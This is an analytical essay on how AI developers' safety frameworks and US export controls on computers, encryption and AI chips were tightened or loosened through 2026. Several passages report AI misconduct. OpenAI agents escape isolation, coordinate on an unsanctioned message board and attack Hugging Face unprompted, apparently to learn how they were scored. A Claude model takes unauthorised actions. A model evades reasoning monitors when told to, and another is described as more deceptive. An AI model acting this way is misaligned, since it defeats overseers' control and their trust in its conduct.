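Anthropic removed the lower AI research threshold when it was close to taking effect. If a model had crossed it, the company would have had to make an affirmative case that it had mitigated the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

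Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which the February text defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
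- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race with one careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors all have highly capable models, and two of the three can show that theirs are safe. Neither promise requires Anthropic to wait, because it has no lead and not every competitor is careful. The promise to wait while ahead may rarely apply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has since written that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", in an essay covered by *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it could adopt it at similar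 cost, but this does not necessarily mean a delay.

Under the Roadmap, Anthropic publicly sets goals with target dates and reports whether it met them. It says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't reach it. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, that did at least as well as all the outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding them. The company had only "moderate confidence" of doing so by 1 January 2027, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October 2026.

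In a Risk Report, Anthropic must estimate the overall danger from its models and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on unreleased models and another on how its argument about misaligned models might be wrong, such as if the models have hidden abilities. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models already being dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the report. The trust can therefore block a decision to go ahead on those grounds, but it can't stop the board from amending the policy to remove the approval requirement.

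Anthropic must get outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers of the public version could not judge the report's conclusions. No model met that standard in February, though Anthropic was already running trial reviews. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

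### The smaller revisions

Anthropic also issued six smaller revisions, some before the rewrite and some after. It presented most of them as clarifications, but some changed what the company had to do.

| Version | Tighter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Adds a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes | Ends the duty to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one |
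| 2.2 (May 2025) | None | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | None | The AI research threshold requires overall progress to double; a doubling of researchers' productivity is not enough |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | The trust approves outside reviewers, can request a review and receives regular briefings | None |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | The threshold for novel weapons covers harm on the scale of COVID-19, where it had covered only harm far beyond it | The model must be able to replace scarce experts, where significant help had been enough |
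| 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report | Fewer employees are sure to see the unredacted report; the report can leave out the latest 30 days; the AI research threshold is harder to reach |

Version 2.2 changed a single footnote, which narrowed the ASL-3 standard in the same month that Anthropic activated it and had to start meeting it. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one did not significantly affect the risk.

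Hubinger had also cited the duty that version 2.1 removed when he defended the policy, telling the sceptic that Anthropic was committed to developing the conditions for the next halt by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic dropped that commitment two months before activating ASL-3, arguing that capability thresholds don't group naturally into levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

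Anthropic has revised the AI research threshold twice since the rewrite, and the July change shows how much the definition matters. Suppose AI tools double the rate of progress while other factors halve it. Under version 3.4, this would not meet the threshold, because overall progress has not sped up. Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.4 also counts the threshold as met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

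Since February, most of the tightening has affected who sees and reviews Anthropic's reasoning, while most of the loosening has affected when its safeguards or reviews apply, so the changes do not cancel out.

### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had worked with the evaluation organisation METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He defended the rewrite, in a personal capacity, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that the company was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause.

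Karnofsky's main complaint was that rigid promises distorted safety work. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop alone, which he thought would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but he expected the problem to grow. Anthropic also prepared for ASL-4 with less urgency than for ASL-3, because protecting a model from state-backed hackers seemed unachievable on the expected timetable. He compared the Roadmap to a runner who gets a faster time by aiming for a personal record than by aiming for the world record.

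Karnofsky's account suggests that the old policy worked when its targets were achievable. He credits it with making Claude much harder to jailbreak for help with weapons, because dozens of decisions across the company had to serve a goal that everyone knew was public. He thinks the policy worked mainly because missing the goal would have been embarrassing, and much less because of the threat of a pause. If he is right, the Roadmap could keep most of the benefit. But he designed the replacement, and he says he can't be confident in this judgement.

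He also objected to critics treating any move toward weaker self-binding as dishonourable, and said he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had seen future changes that way. A company that expects a severe backlash whenever it loosens a promise has a reason to promise little at the start, so public insistence that safety promises should only tighten could produce weaker promises.

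Mowshowitz, who writes a widely followed newsletter on AI, answered that people had relied on the promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz argues that this impression helped the company by reassuring people who were deciding whether to work there or support it. He thinks breaking the promise makes later promises less credible to the public and to other companies that might have to coordinate with Anthropic.

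The two sides agree on more than the word "broken" suggests. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to use it, and Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it. They dispute the purpose of the original commitment. If it was a target to motivate employees, Anthropic could replace it with a better target and lose little. But the Roadmap cannot replace an assurance to outsiders that Anthropic would stop building dangerous models under stated conditions, because missing a goal does not oblige the company to stop. Hubinger's comment and the employees' remarks to Habryka show that at least some senior people presented the commitment to outsiders as an assurance.

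Williams and Freund, on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They valued the Risk Reports, especially because they cover models that the company uses only internally. They still thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a company that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more scrutiny than one that publishes a worrying report. They suggested modest promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency.

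### The tightening of autumn 2026

Anthropic's practice became stricter within months of the rewrite. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, a Claude model took unauthorised actions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress across the industry. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who have roughly an employee's access and who check the company's safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.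 He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators have since started work, and a White House accord has advocated similar steps for other companies.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation and described further voluntary steps. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing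 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Anthropic has not added any of these steps to the policy. Version 3.4 predates all of them and does not require Anthropic to host embedded evaluators, wait 14 days or delay pretraining. Its only related provision is a clarification, dating from version 3.1, that Anthropic remains free to pause in situations its commitments do not cover. Amodei called the measures first steps that "we hope to formalize over time". The Roadmap goes a little further. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the October edition includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, but Roadmap goals do not bind the company.

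Anthropic could therefore drop any of the autumn measures without using the amendment procedure or adding to the changelog, although it would have to explain itself to everyone who had read the essays. That flexibility also made the measures quick to adopt. Karnofsky had pushed for the February rewrite for about a year, whereas Amodei announced the whole autumn programme in less than three months.

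The autumn measures count against the idea that safety rules can only loosen, since new evidence of danger made Anthropic more cautious while it was still in a close race. But they have not reversed the February loosening. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time, which the original duty to pause was supposed to avoid.

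Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours pausing AI research and negotiating an international slowdown, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

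The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the time AI is automating more and more of its own development. The group estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the whole industry would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

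Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. The autumn measures did not persuade him to support its strategy. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) still called the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

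## Safety frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

Seven of the twelve developers with a safety framework had revised it at least once by September 2026. Zhu compared the old and new texts to see whether they had become looser or tighter. The other five developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) were still on their first version.

### Twelve revisions, commitment by commitment

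Zhu traced twelve revisions. For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the later one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Zhu then identified commitments in the later version that had no counterpart in the earlier one.

This produced 710 entries, of which 173 were new commitments. Companies left about 230 of the old commitments materially unchanged and changed 306. They weakened, removed or relocated 230 of those 306 (75%).

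| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Weakening share of changes to old commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% |
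| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% |
| xAI, February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 63% |
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% |

(The rows add up to 307 changes to old commitments, one more than the total in Zhu's text.)

Weakenings were a minority in only three revisions: Google DeepMind's and Meta's of April 2026, and xAI's of December 2025, which changed only four existing commitments. No single company drives the overall result. Without Anthropic, the share of weakenings would still be 67%. The share was similar before and after California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026, at 78% and 72%. The result depends more on the coding rule that counts mixed changes as weakenings. If all 54 mixed changes were counted as strengthenings instead, the share would fall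 to about 58%.

Zhu is the study's only human coder. A Claude model drafted all 710 entries. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 turned up one error. Claude models repeated the coding three times, and Zhu reviewed the 249 entries on which any of these runs disagreed. In a sample of 50 entries, the weakening share was 77% and 78% under two other Claude models' coding, compared with 85% under Zhu's.

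That is reasonable evidence that the codebook gives consistent results about direction, but it doesn't show that a second person would have made the same distinctions. The models all come from Anthropic and may share blind spots. Anthropic is also one of the companies studied and accounts for a third of all the changes. Zhu has published every passage with the code assigned to it, so critics can redo the coding.

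### What the companies told their readers

The study also checked whether someone who read only a company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn about each change. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. At the other companies, the accounts failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

Those figures treat a vague mention as no mention. Microsoft's changelog, for example, mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the company now has to discuss improvements to the framework every twelve months instead of every six. If such hints count as disclosure, the share of changes left undisclosed falls to 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings, a gap that chance could easily produce. Companies were therefore vaguer about weakenings than about strengthenings, but hardly more likely to omit them entirely.

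Developers sometimes edit a framework without changing its version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework file but kept the same label. It deleted a few words, so the framework now covered only models that exceed the most advanced capabilities, and no longer models that match them. Zhu found nine such replacements across the industry, most of which only corrected typos and links.

### Do the additions change the result?

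If new commitments count as tightening, the headline reverses. The 173 additions and 76 strengthenings come to 249, slightly more than the 230 weakenings.

But the additions are weak evidence for that conclusion. A third of them come from Meta's revision alone. Naver, a South Korean company, published only a summary of its first framework in English, so some of its apparent additions may be old commitments that the summary left out. The count also depends on what a coder treats as the same promise. In its February 2026 rewrite, for example, Anthropic dropped its old triggers for a full assessment and introduced regular Risk Reports. A coder could record one removal and one addition if the two rules seem unrelated, or a single weakening if the second seems to replace the first. Zhu first recorded a removal, then changed it to a weakening on review.

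Counting every commitment equally is a bigger problem, and it affects both totals. By count, Meta's revision is a clear tightening, with 70 additions and strengthenings against 11 weakenings. One of the 11 changes what Meta does when a model reaches its "high" risk threshold, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This change is hard to score because the old text also told Meta to bring the risk down to moderate, and the new one forbids release unless Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards will withstand deliberate attacks. How to read the change matters more than the other 80 entries, and it depends on whether Meta can be trusted to judge that evidence honestly. A reader who thinks so may see little loss, while one who doesn't will see the end of the framework's firmest rule.

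By Zhu's count, OpenAI's April 2025 revision is among the most lopsided towards weakening in the set, with 30 weakenings and two strengthenings. Yet AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". The reviewer thought it explained more sensibly how tests and safeguards fit together, and welcomed its prominent treatment of misaligned models used inside the company, a danger the old version had covered in one sentence. The new framework also introduced public reports on how well OpenAI's safeguards work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. But OpenAI stopped tracking models' power to persuade, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz rejected that argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

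The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its headline, which is that when developers changed an existing promise, they usually weakened it. Whether a framework became stricter overall depends on how much its new promises add, which can't be determined by counting them.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical, and requires stronger safeguards for Critical ones. OpenAI (2025) announced this version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, where it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

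OpenAI attached four conditions to any such adjustment. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of skilled attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40%. The last condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 41%. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it is weakest in this situation. Attackers can already use the rival's model, so a second poorly protected model adds less danger than the first did. A third company with the same clause could then reason the same way. The least careful developer would determine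 how far the others could lower their safeguards, which is the gradual slide that GovAI warned about.

The promise to acknowledge any adjustment is more useful because it would at least make the loosening visible. OpenAI also listed the clause in its changelog, but it left out two less conspicuous changes that Zhu found. One was a footnote that ordinarily exempts a model from further safety measures if OpenAI compressed or fine-tuned it from a model below the High level. The other made it optional for OpenAI to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, which it had previously promised to do.

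Google DeepMind made a similar move five months later. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework added a provision that lets the company consider, when deciding whether to deploy a model, how much risk the model adds beyond what competitors have already released.

### Google DeepMind's missing number

The same revision changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old text applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new text applies to a model that "has been used" for this, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

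Zhu treats the removal of "2x" as the important change, one of several cases in which a number was dropped from a threshold. Taken alone, this case is marginal because the figure followed "e.g.", and under Zhu's own rule for lists, an example introduced that way is not binding.

The missing baseline has a larger effect, because "historical rates" could mean the rate in 2020–24, a more recent rate, or an average over several decades. Suppose AI progress ran at a rate of 1 in 2020–24, rose to 1.6 through ordinary improvements, and then rose to 2.2 because of a new model. The new rate is more than double the 2020–24 rate, which meets the old example, but it is 38% above the recent rate, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether that is substantial.

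Deleting "can" may be the most important change. The threshold used to apply once tests showed that a model could speed up research, even if nobody had used it that way. It now applies only after the model has been used and progress has accelerated, although an if-then commitment is supposed to put safeguards in place before the danger arrives.

A numerical threshold can still be lax. Until June 2026, xAI's criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie. xAI then replaced the number with a general statement that it would decide whether each risk was acceptable. The change removed a rule that outsiders could check, though that rule had given them little protection.

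### Did the frameworks start too strict?

Loosening a rule is less worrying if the rule was too strict. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%. At least by this standard, the frameworks had far more room to tighten than to loosen.

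The standard is demanding for such a young field, and several of the same researchers had helped design it. A framework that is weak overall can also contain one promise that is too hard to keep, which is how Anthropic described its duty to pause. But the low scores make it unlikely that three-quarters of the changes to existing promises were made to correct rules that were too strict. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened "without clear justification".

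They found that every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it was willing to accept, which helps to explain why such arguments are hard to settle. If a company had said, for example, that it would tolerate a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a given disaster, outsiders could ask whether its revised safeguards still met that limit. Without a figure, a company can describe almost any revision as an adjustment to new evidence.

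The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, which relied on a panel's judgement, found that four companies had retreated from their pause commitments. This finding avoids the problem of equal weights because it focuses on the promise that would burden a company most, but it depends more on the reviewers' own views. One of the four companies paused within weeks of the index.

### The break-in and the first Critical rating

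In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The agents got round the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) recounts that they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and then Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

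OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. Meanwhile, Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, was doing so well on hacking tests that OpenAI could no longer rule out a Critical rating. No earlier OpenAI model had been rated above High for cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

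Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The if-then commitment worked as it should, because OpenAI acted when a Critical rating was still only a possibility. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety. How much the written commitment contributed to these decisions is unclear. OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down, and it might well have stopped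 without any policy after its agents attacked another firm.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had in the meantime required stronger isolation for any job that runs model-written code. It had also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the jobs it considered riskiest, to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

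These steps were a large sacrifice for a company in a close race. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI's steps show that competition does not always loosen safety rules.

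The slowdown was short, though. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. OpenAI itself judged the safeguards sufficient. Its evidence, set out in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), included a test modelled on the break-in. The previous model, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a group of testers.

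OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over the written reasoning that the monitors read, and it sometimes evaded them when testers told it to. A requirement to monitor that reasoning could therefore provide less protection with each generation of models. A LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argued that short pauses in training will not mean very much if OpenAI can train most of a successor within about a week.

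The Financial Times reported in August that in July, the month of the break-in, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which applies the framework. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching Critical thresholds that it had mostly drafted in 2023 (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The company used milder language in its own post that day, promising to "evolve" the framework to cover the new safeguards across training and deployment.

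OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Its *Safety* page lists a revised guide to how its models should behave, from October, and a new tool for stopping AI workloads, from November, but no new framework. The latest version is from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document explaining how it meets new legal requirements, but described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Without a new text to compare with the old one, the rewrite can't yet be counted as a tightening or a loosening.

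OpenAI's statements since August suggest that it will set stricter requirements for itself in some respects. On 28 September, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the detailed arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration for now, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

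OpenAI has also been stricter in practice. Reuters reported on the same day, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

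A developer gives up more by shelving a finished model than by publishing a promise, so shelving one is stronger evidence of tightening than any changelog entry. But the requirements OpenAI has introduced since August, like Anthropic's autumn measures, are not in the company's framework, so OpenAI can relax them just as easily.

The timing of OpenAI's revision to its framework gives some reason for caution. A promise to stop at a distant threshold doesn't constrain a developer until a model reaches it, and Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause as its own models were approaching the higher thresholds. OpenAI is at a similar point, since its next models may well be Critical from the start. The current framework would require Critical safeguards for each of them during development. Keeping that requirement will matter more than the number of commitments the new version adds.

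## US export controls on computers, encryption and AI chips

Export controls are legally binding, unlike safety frameworks, but the US executive branch can change most of them almost as easily as a company can rewrite its own policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence and which buyers get one. Its controls on computing are meant to keep American technology from foreign militaries, above all China's. Since 2022 they have also limited who can train the most capable AI models. Most of the history of two older controls, on fast computers and on encryption, took place before 2002.

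### Computers that outgrew the limits

In the 1990s the US government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). At the start of the decade, a computer counted as a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS. The Clinton administration had raised that threshold to 1,500 by 1994, and in January 1996 it switched to limits that depended on the buyer's country. Close allies could buy almost anything. In a middle group of countries, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, civilian buyers needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers needed one above 2,000. Presidents then raised the civilian limit five times in two and a half years.

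| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in the middle group (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Computer makers lobbied for each increase, and the Cold War body that had coordinated Western export controls dissolved in 1994. But the strongest pressure came from the fact that ordinary computers had become fast enough to fall under the rules. Apple's television advertisement for the Power Mac G4, which showed the computer surrounded by tanks, promoted a desktop machine from 1999 that was fast enough to be covered.

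Congress had tried to slow the loosening. In 1997, after it emerged that Silicon Graphics had sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress made exporters give ten days' notice before selling the middle group any machine above 2,000 MTOPS. The president could raise that threshold only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days. Nobody was proposing to lower it, so in practice the wait delayed only increases. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000, and presidents of both parties went on raising the limits.

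A fixed limit becomes stricter as computers improve, so raising it doesn't always loosen the rule. If speeds doubled every eighteen months, a limit of 7,000 in January 1996 would have had to reach 112,000 by January 2002 just to cover the same share of the market. The actual limit was 70% higher, so on that assumption most of the 27-fold increase kept the rule as strict as before, and the rest loosened it. Buyers could also wire many permitted machines together into a more powerful cluster, which the limit on single machines did little to prevent.

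### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could readily export only products with 40-bit keys. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. A machine that could try them all in one second would take 18 hours to try every 56-bit key, and far longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key, the length Americans could already use at home.

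In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. The administration announced in September 1998 that it would drop that condition. In January 2000 it let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review.

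The limits no longer made technical sense. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days using spare time on university and research computers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. American software companies complained that foreign rivals were selling strong encryption that they could not export. The FBI and the National Security Agency opposed loosening the controls, but by 1999 more than 250 members of the House had sponsored a bill to lift them. That year a federal appeals court also ruled that some of the controls violated free speech, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The administration loosened the controls before Congress or the courts could force it to.

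No later president has restored these controls, which makes encryption the closest example of a downward ratchet in the export record. Competition was part of the reason, as the theory predicts. But by 2000 anyone with an internet connection could also download strong encryption, so a new ban would have burdened American sellers without taking the software away from anyone.

### The sequence for AI chips

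BIS resumed major controls on computing hardware in October 2022, this time on the chips that train and run AI models. It has since changed direction twice.

| Date | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS requires licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making such chips | Tighter |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS rewrites the limits to catch redesigned chips and covers more than 40 further countries | Tighter |
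| 15 January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing to the whole world, with caps for most countries | Tighter |
| 9 April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip built to fit the 2023 limits | Tighter |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | The government promises and then issues H20 licences | Looser |
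| 15 January 2026 | BIS opens sales to China of the much faster H200 to case-by-case review | Looser |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips in data centres abroad that provide substantial computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

Five of the eight steps tightened the controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds a clear long-term trend towards stricter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". That fairly describes the scope of the controls, which now cover more countries, products and uses than in 2022.

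The trend is less clear on the central question of which chips China may buy. BIS rates chips by total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The 2022 rule covered chips rated 4,800 or higher, a threshold about 30% of the rating of Nvidia's H100, the best chip at the time. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of chips rated up to 21,000, nearly 60% of the rating of Nvidia's B200, which belongs to the next generation, Blackwell. The H200 has the same rating as the H100, so chips as powerful as those the 2022 rule kept from China could now go there legally.

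BIS attached conditions, set out in the Federal Register (2026). An exporter must certify that American customers will face no delays and that shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia faced a stricter policy than one in Shanghai.

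The AI Diffusion Rule had the most unusual history of the eight. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office. It exempted 18 allies from most limits and capped exports to most other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also added a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. After industry and allied governments protested, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule but left the text in place. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026, as part of the rule on remote access. Anyone who dates the loosening by amendments to the text would therefore place it a year and a half late.

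### Chips built to fit the limits

Engineers can design a product to fall just below a numerical limit. The October 2022 rule applied only to chips with both a processing rating of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a rating of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing rating but a connection speed of 400. It later modified the H100 in the same way and called the result the H800.

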